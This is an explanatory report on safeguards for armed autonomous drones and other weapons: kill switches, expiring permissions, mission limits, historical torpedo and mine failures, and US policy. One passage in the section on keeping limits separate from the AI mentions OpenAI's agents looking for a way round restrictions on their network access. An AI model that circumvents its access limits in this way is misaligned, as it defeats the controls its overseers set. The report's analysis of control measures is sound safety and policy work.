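The Insider reported that the drone missed its presumed target because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. The three people may therefore have died because the drone steered poorly rather than because its software mistook them for something else. Their deaths could still count as unintended, but the attack on the petrol station was deliberate. Local officials told the newspaper that Russia's tests had targeted pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as military recruitment centres.

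A kill switch could not have worked on this drone because it had no way to receive orders. Even with a good video link, an operator might have seen the wall coming only a few seconds in advance, and drivers in a simulator needed about that long just to take the wheel. An abort order at that point could have dropped a live warhead among the same houses, so only a command to disarm the warhead would have helped much. A kill switch also protects people only if its operators want to stop the attack, and these operators had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city.

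Russia could probably find out afterwards what the drones had hit. Antena 3 reports that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record strikes, and that people believe spies in the city report on the damage. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, the air defence commander, said the Russians were looking for errors and would correct them. They could use this information to improve later drones, but they could not have called off this one.

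### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist reported on June 10, 2026, that Ukraine had used drones without a link about two years earlier, based on an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* mentions the report without saying that the test was old, so a reader could easily think it was recent.

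As retold in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, a Ukrainian unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a flight of about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Kokhanovskyy said the unit had no connection to the drones or video from them, and that anything the drones saw would die. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit targets including a couple of soldiers and a truck.

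The evidence is thin. Nobody recorded the attacks, and according to OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), Kokhanovskyy was not there and the Ukrainian defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. HuffPost Greece says he supplied the technology, while the Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) says he stressed that the drones were not his company's. Dead soldiers on that part of the front could easily have been killed by another weapon. But Kokhanovskyy had less reason than usual to exaggerate, because he described the test as a one-off and was admitting to something his government says it prohibits.

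If his account is right, the unit gave up the first two requirements for a kill switch before launch, so it could not have seen a mistake or stopped one. The test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack, which added to the risk because the unit's own side may have been moving forward. Ukrainian officials told New Scientist that they keep a person in charge of the final decision partly to avoid attacks on their own troops.

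### How an enemy can use the link

An army could fit every drone with a radio for stop orders, but an enemy could jam the signal. Operators' transmissions can also reveal their location, and Antena 3 reports that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. An enemy who learns to forge the order could stop an attack just before it arrives.

Forgery is the easiest of these to prevent. Headquarters can attach a digital signature to each order, and the drone can check it before obeying. The drone's key can be one that checks signatures but can't create them, so an enemy who captures one drone can't use its key to stop the others. Each order also needs a serial number or timestamp, or the enemy could record a genuine stop order and replay it the next day. These techniques are old and well understood, but armies may skip such precautions on cheap weapons, as Russia apparently did when it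 left its drones' computers unencrypted.

A thief who stole the signing key from headquarters could still disarm the whole fleet at once. Giving each unit its own key would limit how many drones a thief could disarm with one stolen key, but the army could then no longer stop every drone with a single order, and stopping them all in an emergency would take longer. In the earlier example of 50 faulty drones, a supervisor who had to halt them one at a time prevented few of the casualties.

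Short-range links are harder to jam or locate. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a signal from a friendly transmitter one kilometre away reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than one from an equally powerful jammer ten kilometres away. The nearby transmitter can also use less power, which makes it harder to locate. But a drone far behind enemy lines is closer to jammers than to friendly transmitters, so the jammers have the advantage. An aircraft that followed the drone and relayed orders would solve this, though the enemy could shoot the aircraft down.

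A drone can avoid revealing itself by receiving orders without transmitting anything. Its operator would then not know what it was attacking, so the kill switch would be useful mainly when the operator learned from someone else that the drone should be stopped, for instance from friendly troops under fire or a government that had just agreed to a ceasefire.

### Permission that expires

None of these measures makes jamming impossible, so designers have to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it carries on, enemy jamming or a broken radio can block a stop order. If it disarms, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, without forging a stop order.

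The safer default is for a faulty drone's permission to attack to expire unless its supervisor regularly renews it. If no renewal arrives in time, the drone disarms. This also works if the supervisor has fallen asleep or died. Deciding how long each permission should last is difficult.

Suppose the drone from earlier loses its link just after a renewal, and every attack after that is wrong. The drone has eight missiles, attacks every two minutes and causes three casualties each time. Suppose also that ordinary losses of signal last three minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so short ones are more common than long ones. All these numbers are invented.

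| Permission lasts | Wrong attacks before a faulty drone disarms | Casualties | Losses of signal that would disarm a healthy drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 3 | 72% |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 9 | 19% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 24 | Under 1% |

A 15-minute permission prevents nothing, because the drone fires all its missiles before it disarms. A one-minute permission limits the drone to one wrong attack, but most ordinary interruptions then end its mission. Five minutes might be a fair compromise for a drone that hunts radars, since its owners lose only an opportunity when it disarms unnecessarily. A drone that attacked once an hour could have a half-hour permission and still make only one wrong attack.

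The last column assumes that interruptions happen by chance. An enemy who knew the rule would jam the drone for six minutes every time. The army would then gain little from the drone's autonomy, because resisting jamming was one of the main reasons for it. The drone would still have some advantage over a remotely piloted one, because a renewal is a tiny message compared with live video. The army can send it slowly and repeat it many times, which makes it harder to block.

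Renewal also has to involve a real decision. If a computer at headquarters renewed every permission automatically, each renewal would show only that the radio worked. A supervisor who pressed the same button every five minutes for months might also start renewing permission without checking what the drone was doing. Designers could show the supervisor an image of the drone's last target before each renewal, but this would require the larger, more easily jammed link that the tiny message was meant to avoid.

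### A gun that cannot simply stop

Disarming a missile defence gun during an attack may be the most dangerous option. Suppose a ship's gun is about to fire at what its radar shows as an incoming missile, but a crew member suspects it is a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. A real missile would kill 100 sailors if it got through. Assuming the gun hits whatever it fires at, stopping it saves lives on average only if the chance that the missile is real is below about 2%. If the suspected aircraft were an airliner with 200 people aboard, that threshold would be about 67%.

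The crew may have a minute or less and no way to estimate such a probability. But the example shows that no single setting is safe for every target, so a crew with only an on-off switch has no good option. It would be better if they could refuse one target while the gun kept defending the ship against others. Engineers can also block the gun from firing in directions where friendly ships lie, as physical end-stops were supposed to do on the anti-aircraft guns in South Africa. If missiles were arriving slowly, the crew could also switch the whole gun to human approval for each shot.

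Expiring permission is a poor fit for such a gun. The crew can send permission by cable, so jamming is a small problem, but battle damage might cut the cable just when the ship most needs protection. If that happens, the gun should probably keep defending the ship, perhaps firing only at fast objects heading straight towards it. This would put friendly aircraft at some risk. A ship that also has another kind of defence could be more cautious.

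All of these measures can be too slow. The accidental burst from the Phalanx gun on the USS Jarrett ended before anyone could have reached a switch. A stop button on such a gun mainly helps prevent a second burst.

### When the switch fails

The Reaper's commanders could shoot it down as a last resort because a fighter was within reach and the drone was flying a steady course and not attacking anyone. They would have had far less chance of stopping the imaginary drone that fires all eight of its missiles within a quarter of an hour. Shooting down fifty such drones would take many fighters or interceptors, which the army might need against enemy aircraft. An army's air defences may also fail to stop one of its own weapons if that weapon was designed to evade the enemy's defences.

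Even when defenders can bring down a drone, its wreckage can still endanger people on the ground. The Reaper crashed on a remote mountainside, partly because its controller regained the link in time to aim it. Over a city, defenders may have to choose between letting a drone continue and dropping it on people below.

Warning people to get out of the way works best when the weapon is slow or has a predictable course. When the Fire Scout strayed, air traffic authorities could in principle have moved other aircraft out of its path. People on the ground in Zaporizhzhia have only seconds to react, so they prepare in advance. Rzeczpospolita reports that Ukrainians have stretched anti-drone nets over hundreds of kilometres of road, and that people put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets would be useless against a drone flying to programmed coordinates.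 They might also divert an AI-guided drone to another target nearby, which could put neighbours in more danger.

If nobody can stop the weapon or reach it, people have to keep clear and wait for it to run out of fuel. A large drone can stay in the air longer than even a Harpy. The Predator that disappeared in 2017 had been flying for about 16 hours when its crew lost control. Forces that could track the weapon would not have to avoid the whole area within its range.

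A weapon that has run out of fuel can still be dangerous, because it may come down with its ammunition unused. The Predator that crashed in April 2009 was carrying a Hellfire missile, and nobody reached the wreckage until the next day. Some of Russia's AI-guided drones landed in Zaporizhzhia without exploding, so bomb disposal crews presumably had to make their warheads safe before investigators could open the computers.

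## How much do limits on time, area, targets and ammunition help?

People set the limits of a bounded mission before launch, so the limits still apply when the radio fails or the operator is asleep. Scharre writes that control over an autonomous system consists of predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. Without a radio link, operators can only predict, and limits make prediction much easier. A commander may not know which radar a drone will attack, but can be sure that it will fire no more than two missiles if it carries only two.

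The limit holds even if nobody knows how often the drone fails, which is useful because estimates of rare failures can differ enormously. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Officers could disagree just as widely about a new drone.

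### Limits on a single weapon

A time limit caps the intervention time. An onboard clock can disconnect the firing circuit when the limit is reached, or the drone can carry only enough fuel to last until then. Like an expiring permission, the limit helps only if it expires before the drone has fired all its missiles. For the eight-missile drone in the earlier example, a four-minute limit would allow two wrong attacks, while a half-hour limit would prevent none.

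Engineers have to choose when a drone's time limit starts. If it starts at launch, a headwind could use up the time before the drone arrives. If it starts on arrival, it never starts in a drone that gets lost, so a cautious designer would set both limits. A time limit also cancels outdated orders. Without one, a drone could still be searching for targets after friendly troops had captured the area or after a ceasefire.

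A geographic boundary limits where a weapon can attack. The drone compares its position with stored coordinates and keeps its weapons locked outside them. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes LOCAAS, an American munition with such a boundary that was designed to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and then search a "kill box" of 62 square miles, about eight miles on each side. The munition passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer mission. A data link could have solved this problem, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to exploit.

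A long flight can force planners to draw a larger boundary. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large, and it may contain many more ships that nobody meant to attack.

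A boundary also fails if the drone miscalculates its own position. An enemy can jam satellite signals so that the receiver loses its position, but engineers can program the drone to lock its weapons when this happens. False signals are more dangerous because the receiver reports a wrong position and gives no warning. In 2013 researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to lead a yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm on its bridge. If a drone's receiver were wrong by ten kilometres, the drone would enforce a boundary ten kilometres from the intended one.

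Inertial sensors, which calculate position from the drone's own movements, are immune to false signals, but their errors grow with time. Comparing their readings with the satellite receiver's would expose a sudden jump in position, though an enemy might shift the false position slowly enough to avoid detection. Commanders can also keep the drone away from the edges of its area. A one-mile margin inside the LOCAAS box would protect against a one-mile error but shrink the search area from 62 square miles to about 35.

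Even if a weapon's position is known perfectly, civilians may enter the area where it is permitted to attack. A valley that was empty at launch can fill with families fleeing the fighting, and operators cannot send new instructions to a drone without a communications link. Area limits are safest in places that civilians can hardly reach. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because the mine did not target surface ships, there were no civilian objects that deep, and friendly submarine crews would know where the minefields were.

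A list of permitted target types reduces inherent hazard. Software on board enforces the list by blocking attacks on any target that doesn't match, but it relies on a classifier that can be wrong. If missile launchers are on the list and the classifier labels a school bus as one, the software will allow an attack on the bus.

A target list is more reliable if it depends on a feature that is hard to mistake. *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019) points out that only a heavy vehicle should set off an anti-vehicle mine, which protects a child on foot, although the mine can't distinguish a tank from a large truck. Using two kinds of sensor also helps. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each submunition uses both laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle.

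A drone can identify its target correctly and still make an attack that nobody wanted. Scharre notes that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it can't come back, whereas an army could send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis. If that drone attacked an enemy radar before war had started, a target list wouldn't have prevented it, because the radar would be on the list. Preventing the attack would take a boundary that kept the drone on its own side of the border, or a lock that only a person could open.

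An ammunition cap limits how many missiles a drone can fire. It is the hardest limit to defeat because the army can enforce it by loading fewer missiles, which no software error or enemy signal can override. The army could instead load eight missiles and use a counter in the firing circuit that requires a person's permission after the second. This is more convenient, but the counter can break. Neither method makes the first wrong attack less likely or less harmful.

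Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposes judging weapons on three factors: how long they can attack without human control, how large and how populated the area is, and how well they discriminate between targets. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest. An air-to-air missile that flies for a few minutes at a chosen aircraft does well. An uncrewed vessel that could reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact does worse, though Cook suggests regular check-ins, a smaller patrol area or narrower targeting criteria would help.

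This test gives too much credit for discrimination. A manufacturer could justify a 90-day mission by showing that its classifier was excellent, but if the classifier then failed, the weapon could attack the wrong things for up to 90 days. Limits on time, area and ammunition still work when the classifier is wrong, so the classifier's accuracy is a poor reason to relax them.

### Fifty drones without a link

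Limits on a fleet reduce the total damage its weapons could do. The simplest is a limit on how many are active at once. Commanders mostly enforce it by launching fewer drones, but engineers can also build it into them. For example, each drone could require a physical key to arm, and the unit could be given only ten keys. If a drone didn't return, its key would be missing too, so the unit couldn't have more than ten armed drones in the air even if the missing one were still flying.

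Staggering launches gives the army a chance to notice a fault before it has sent every drone. In the earlier calculation, 50 drones with a shared fault and no link made 400 wrong attacks and caused 1,200 casualties. If the army launched ten first and saw them attacking the wrong targets, it could cancel the other 40. It could also limit each drone to two missiles.

| Launch plan | Drones launched | Missiles per drone | Wrong attacks | Casualties |
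|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 50 | 8 | 400 | 1,200 |
| All at once, with a cap | 50 | 2 | 100 | 300 |
| Ten first, the rest cancelled | 10 | 8 | 80 | 240 |
| Ten first with a cap, the rest cancelled | 10 | 2 | 20 | 60 |

The last plan prevents 95% of the casualties, even though nobody can halt any of the drones. But it assumes that the army notices the fault before the second launch. If the army noticed only after launching ten more drones, there would be 40 wrong attacks and 120 casualties. If it never noticed, it would launch all 50 drones, and only the cap would reduce the casualties.

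Without a link, the army has to learn about the fault another way. Friendly troops under attack might call in, or a reconnaissance aircraft might photograph what the drones had hit. The army could also recover recordings from drones that return, but not from munitions that destroy themselves in the attack. The interval between launches therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to collect and examine this evidence.

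A first wave can also miss a fault that affects only some drones. If five of the 50 are faulty and the army picks the first ten at random, there is a 31% chance that all ten are healthy. In that case, the army would launch the other 40, including all five faulty ones. The first wave also tests the drones only in the conditions it meets, so success on a clear morning is little evidence of how they will behave in evening fog.

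Varied software keeps one fault from affecting the whole fleet. Suppose each program the army uses has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If all 50 drones run the same program, there is a 2% chance of 400 wrong attacks. If the army runs five different programs on ten drones each, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one program fails, but a single failure causes only 80 wrong attacks. The average is eight wrong attacks either way.

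This works only if the five programs are independent, which they would not be if engineers trained them all on the same photographs. The army would also have to test five programs instead of one. If it split the same testing budget among them, each might be more likely to fail than the single program would have been.

### Torpedoes that turned back

Navies have needed limits of this kind for about a century, because crews could not recall most older torpedoes after firing them. A torpedo with a steering fault can run in a circle and hit the ship or submarine that fired it. *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, a 1922 American patent, describes a device that would stop a torpedo if its steering failed or it strayed too far off course.

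Two decades later, many American torpedoes still had no such protection. In October 1944 the submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport off the coast of China. According to the U.S. Navy's report on the loss, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew had spent about an hour checking this torpedo and one other, and the steering mechanism had moved freely. The torpedo curved to the left as soon as it came out of its tube. The crew noticed almost immediately and the submarine went to emergency speed, but the torpedo hit it about 20 seconds after firing. Only nine men survived, and 78 died according to *Mark XVIII Torpedo*, a page on the history site WW2DB.

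The Tang's crew were attentive and responded quickly, but they could not save the submarine. The torpedo had one safety limit, but it was too short. Its warhead armed after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds, so that it could not explode right beside the submarine. At its rated speed, the torpedo would have covered about 325 yards in the 20 seconds before it hit the Tang. If it had armed at 400 yards instead, it would probably have struck without exploding. The longer limit would not have prevented any of the crew's hits that night, because every ship they attacked was at least 600 yards away. It might have prevented hits on other patrols, and a torpedo that turned in a wider circle would have armed anyway.

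The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* says a circular run also sank USS Tullibee in March 1944, while the U.S. Navy's report says only that there is evidence for this. WW2DB estimates that fewer than 1% of American torpedoes ran in circles. A fault this rare is easy to miss in testing, but the risk adds up over many shots. The Tang carried 24 torpedoes on its last patrol. Even if only one in 200 circled, a submarine that fired 24 would have an 11% chance of at least one circular run.

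After the Tang's loss, the Navy worked on a device to prevent circular runs. *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, a military specification for a part of the later Mk 37 torpedo, shows how one version worked. The torpedo steered by a gyroscope, which keeps pointing in the same direction when the torpedo turns. If the torpedo turned 165 to 175 degrees from its firing course, electrical contacts in the gyroscope closed and shut the torpedo off just before it could point back the way it came. The contacts withdrew when the torpedo began its attack, because it then had to turn freely to follow its target. The device therefore protected the submarine only while the torpedo was on its way to the search area.

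Homing torpedoes, which steer towards the sound of a ship, needed other limits because they could also home in on a friendly vessel. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes a depth ceiling of about 40 feet on the Mk 24, which aircraft dropped on submerged submarines. If the torpedo rose above that depth, a water-pressure sensor took over and steered it back down, even if it detected a ship above. When the Navy converted the torpedo for submarines to fire at surface ships, it replaced the ceiling with a floor so that the torpedo could not dive and attack the submarine that had fired it.

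The Mk 24 sank 37 submarines, even though the ceiling kept it from attacking submarines on the surface. As a further precaution, Allied aircraft did not drop these torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. A homing torpedo nevertheless once chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter, which shows that such limits can fail in practice. The Naval Submarine League doesn't explain how this happened.

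### Mines that switch themselves off

Landmines show how much harm weapons can do without a time limit. Cook reports that the Soviet Union laid more than 600,000 mines in Afghanistan and attributes over 23,000 deaths since 1979 to them. Each mine could reach only a few feet and explode only once, so the harm was this large because there were so many mines and they lasted so long.

A 1996 treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits how long some anti-personnel mines can stay active. The limit applies to mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance and to those that armies lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work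 after 120 days.

Under these design standards, up to 1,000 mines in a field of 10,000 could still be intact after a month, and up to ten could still work after four months. The backup to self-destruction is a battery that runs flat. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work 99% of the time. This is more achievable than it sounds, because a flat battery disables the mine without a signal, clock or explosive charge. But mines that have sat in mud for months may do worse than the standards require. A mine with a flat battery also contains explosive, so people still have to clear it.

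A 10% failure rate would be poor for an armed drone. If the clocks in five of the 50 drones failed to cut off their weapons, those five could still fire their 40 missiles. The army could follow the mine treaty and add a backup that disables the weapons when a part they need runs out. For instance, the firing circuit could run on a small battery that lasts only slightly longer than the mission.

### Why the limit should be separate from the AI

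An army could write the limits into the AI's instructions, telling it not to fire outside the valley or after noon. Instructions are easy to write and change, and only they can express a limit such as "do not attack if civilians are nearby", which no simple device can measure. But the same software that chooses the targets would have to interpret and follow them. If that software freezes or misreads the situation, the limit may fail too. A misaligned system might interpret the instruction correctly and still look for a way round it, as OpenAI's agents did with the restrictions on their network access.

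A separate device can be much simpler. Suppose a small circuit between the computer and the missiles checks whether there is time left, whether the drone is inside its boundary, and whether it has fired fewer than two missiles. The circuit lets a missile fire only if all three answers are yes. Engineers can test all eight possible combinations of answers, but they can't test every possible input to the AI. Even if the device used a 200-line program, the lowest error rates that Scharre cites for rigorously tested software imply that the program would contain an average of 0.02 to 0.1 errors.

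The device must also have its own source of information. If it gets the drone's position from the AI, an error in the AI can open the lock. The Mk 37's safety contacts had a similar weakness because they were inside the same gyroscope that controlled the torpedo's course. If the gyroscope jammed and turned with the torpedo, the torpedo could circle, and the contacts presumably wouldn't register the turn. A separate sensor would remove that problem, though two satellite receivers on one drone would still accept the same false signal.

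If an officer types the wrong coordinates, simple hardware will enforce a boundary around the wrong village. The circuit also can't stop a drone from crashing into someone, and it offers little protection if the AI is a planning model at headquarters that can ask soldiers to launch other weapons. An army would still want to give the AI good instructions, but it should estimate the worst case assuming the AI ignores them.

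### What limits cost an army

Tight limits can leave a mission unfinished. A commander who needed 400 correct attacks could get them from 50 drones with eight missiles each in about a quarter of an hour. With only ten drones at a time and two missiles per drone, the same job would take 20 waves. At one wave an hour, that is most of a day, and the enemy would have moved or hidden its radars long before then. The commander could raise the limits after a successful first wave, but a fault that appeared later would then do more damage.

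CNAS makes a related objection to rules that would require constant human supervision. One person could release the CBU-105's 40 submunitions in seconds, but supervising them individually would take 40 operators. Work warns that commanders might respond to such a rule by using less precise, unguided weapons that would kill more civilians. In the Second World War, half of American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Very tight mission limits could have the same effect if commanders used artillery because a drone's time limit was too short for it to find a target.

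Work also says that the United States has used weapons with autonomous functions safely and reliably in combat for eight decades. This is too favorable to Patriot, one of the examples. It is also weak evidence that limits work for weapons that search an area, since the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service. The Pentagon's decision to abandon LOCAAS suggests that its leaders at the time did not think a boundary alone made a wide search acceptable.

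A badly chosen limit does the most harm in missile defence. If a ship's battery could fire only eight interceptors before it needed new permission and ten missiles arrived at once, at least two would get through. A time limit that expired during the attack could let even more through. Limits on direction and target type, like those for the ship's gun in the earlier example, suit these weapons better. Commanders can also match the target criteria to the missiles that the local enemy has, which might have saved the Tornado in 2003. But narrower criteria could exclude a missile that nobody knew the enemy had acquired.

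Scharre suggests a similar exception for uncrewed vehicles that have lost contact. They might still be allowed to defend themselves with proportionate force, but not to attack anything else. This would protect an expensive aircraft, but an enemy could provoke it into firing. A commander would have to decide whether saving the aircraft was worth the risk of an attack that nobody had approved.

Very tight limits can work for a strike on a known site. If a reconnaissance aircraft has found a radar on a hilltop, the army can give a drone a boundary a few hundred metres wide, a five-minute window and a single missile. These limits barely reduce the drone's usefulness because it doesn't need to search. If the radar has moved, the drone won't find it and the army loses one opportunity. A person can also check the surroundings before launch, although someone could still walk up the hill afterwards.

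Limits help least in a long search over a populated area. Suppose a drone looks for missile launchers in a region where 2,000 civilian vehicles an hour pass under its sensors, and its classifier mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a launcher, or one every five hours on average. A half-hour mission would have about a 10% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, compared with 63% for a five-hour mission. But crews hide their launchers, and half an hour may be too short to find one.

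An ammunition cap would limit the damage if the classifier failed completely, but it would not prevent the occasional mistake that even a good classifier makes. A target list would rely on the same classifier, and the civilians would be inside the boundary. The army would probably do better to search with unarmed drones and then send an armed one, under tight limits, to where they found a launcher. Some launchers would drive away before the armed drone arrived, and the army would have to accept that loss.

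## Which safeguards do current rules require?

No treaty requires armed drones to have a time limit, an ammunition cap or a kill switch. Amended Protocol II requires similar safeguards for certain mines, but the binding rules for drones are general rules that apply to every weapon.

### The law of war

The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to attack only military targets, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires anyone planning an attack to cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It also requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law.

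The duty to cancel an attack applies only once the mistake is apparent, so it doesn't clearly require a kill switch. If a drone has no communications link, its commander won't find out in time. A lawyer could still argue that sending such a drone into a populated area was itself a failure to take precautions. If that argument succeeded, the law would restrict where commanders may send the drone rather than how engineers build it.

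Each country reviews the legality of its own weapons and can keep the results secret. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews, but the Department of Defense requires them under its own policy. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding.

Some of these reviews may be getting shorter. On September 28, 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a memo that sets a ten-day target for the legal review of a counter-drone weapon, starting once reviewers have the information they need. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials may also give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because a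 base is exposed to drones while it waits for a weapon to stop them. Ten days may be enough to review a gun that fires ordinary ammunition, but it seems short for an image classifier, because reviewers would have to judge how it behaves around civilians and may not know which test data to ask for.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive is much more specific, but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it. Its central requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has never been clearly defined (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), and it does not require a person to approve each attack. When the revised directive came out, Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular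 weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so in effect it has to end the engagement by itself.

The directive sets no numerical limits on time or area, so a commander could intend an eight-hour search over a thousand square miles. It also sets no limit on ammunition. The imaginary drone with eight missiles could fire all of them at friendly radars in 16 minutes without leaving its area or exceeding a one-hour limit. Its designers would still have had to reduce the probability and consequences of such a failure, but only to a level the department considers acceptable.

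Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and a display that shows its status. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither requirement sets a response time.

The directive's only link between the off switch and damage is in its definition of a supervised weapon, which an operator must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that finishes its burst before anyone can react arguably doesn't meet this definition, even if a crew is watching the screen.

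The testing rules are more demanding. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Before fielding the weapon, the military must show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is useful when a whole fleet shares a fault, because the army must either ground the fleet or fly it with the fault until the software is fixed.

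Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Four kinds of weapon are exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The table below applies these rules to weapons described earlier, as if the American military were developing them today.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
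|---|---|---|
| HARM | No | Semi-autonomous, because the crew selects the target |
| Radar-hunting drone that asks before each attack | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no mode for attacking without asking |
| The same drone, with a supervisor who can halt it | Yes | Autonomous, and used to attack rather than defend |
| Harpy | Yes | Autonomous and unsupervised |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | No | Supervised defence against sudden attacks |
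| Drone that finds and jams radios by itself | Probably not | Non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
| CAPTOR mine | No | The directive excludes mines |
| AI model that plans strikes at headquarters | Probably not | Not usually classed as a weapon |

The exemptions are a poor guide to how much damage a weapon might do. A Patriot battery would be exempt from senior review for the same reason as the Phalanx, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The jamming drone would be exempt even if nobody supervised it. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

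A weapon's classification also depends on what the military intends. A drone whose software could choose targets still counts as semi-autonomous if the military has not given it a mode meant for that.

Outsiders can't tell how often the senior review has taken place. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The lack of known reviews could mean that the military had developed few weapons that needed one, or that it kept the approvals secret.

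### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 5 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished the update without releasing it, so outsiders can't tell what has changed, if anything. A Pentagon memo of November 30, which Vincent obtained, sets deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command, including the nomination of a commander by January 7, 2027. None of the deadlines she reports concerns the directive.

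The June memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This covers most of the steps in stopping a weapon, but again without a time limit. The memorandum also orders agencies to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. It provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules will probably be secret.

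In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update will matter only if it changes what counts as an autonomous weapon. Software can combine sensor data, assign targets and work out when to strike, and they expect it will soon do this without an operator. They want the directive to cover any such software, even if it runs on a computer at headquarters. The planning model in the last row of the table would then need a senior review, which seems right given how many weapons it could misdirect.

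Their definition could give the reviewers too many systems to review, though. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and many of them could contribute to a strike. The definition would need to separate software that chooses a target from software that only helps someone else choose, and the near miss with the Chinese ship shows that the two can be hard to tell apart.

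### Doctrine and practice

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, guides commanders in choosing what to attack but does not set requirements for weapons. NDTV reports that the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop". The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI acts while people monitor, which would put the human "on the loop". In the earlier example, moving the human from in the loop to on the loop tripled the number of wrong attacks.

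The doctrine also warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps them responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any.

A Pentagon official told a reporter that the military's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets." Phalanx guns have been able to do both for decades, so the statement is accurate only if "AI" excludes older automation. The official also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not define which decisions are critical. Because these statements are not rules, the Pentagon could change its practice without repealing anything.

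Six principles in a 2021 Pentagon memo encourage oversight and real-time monitoring of AI, but they are not mandatory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects about the principles and published its findings on October 14, 2026. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

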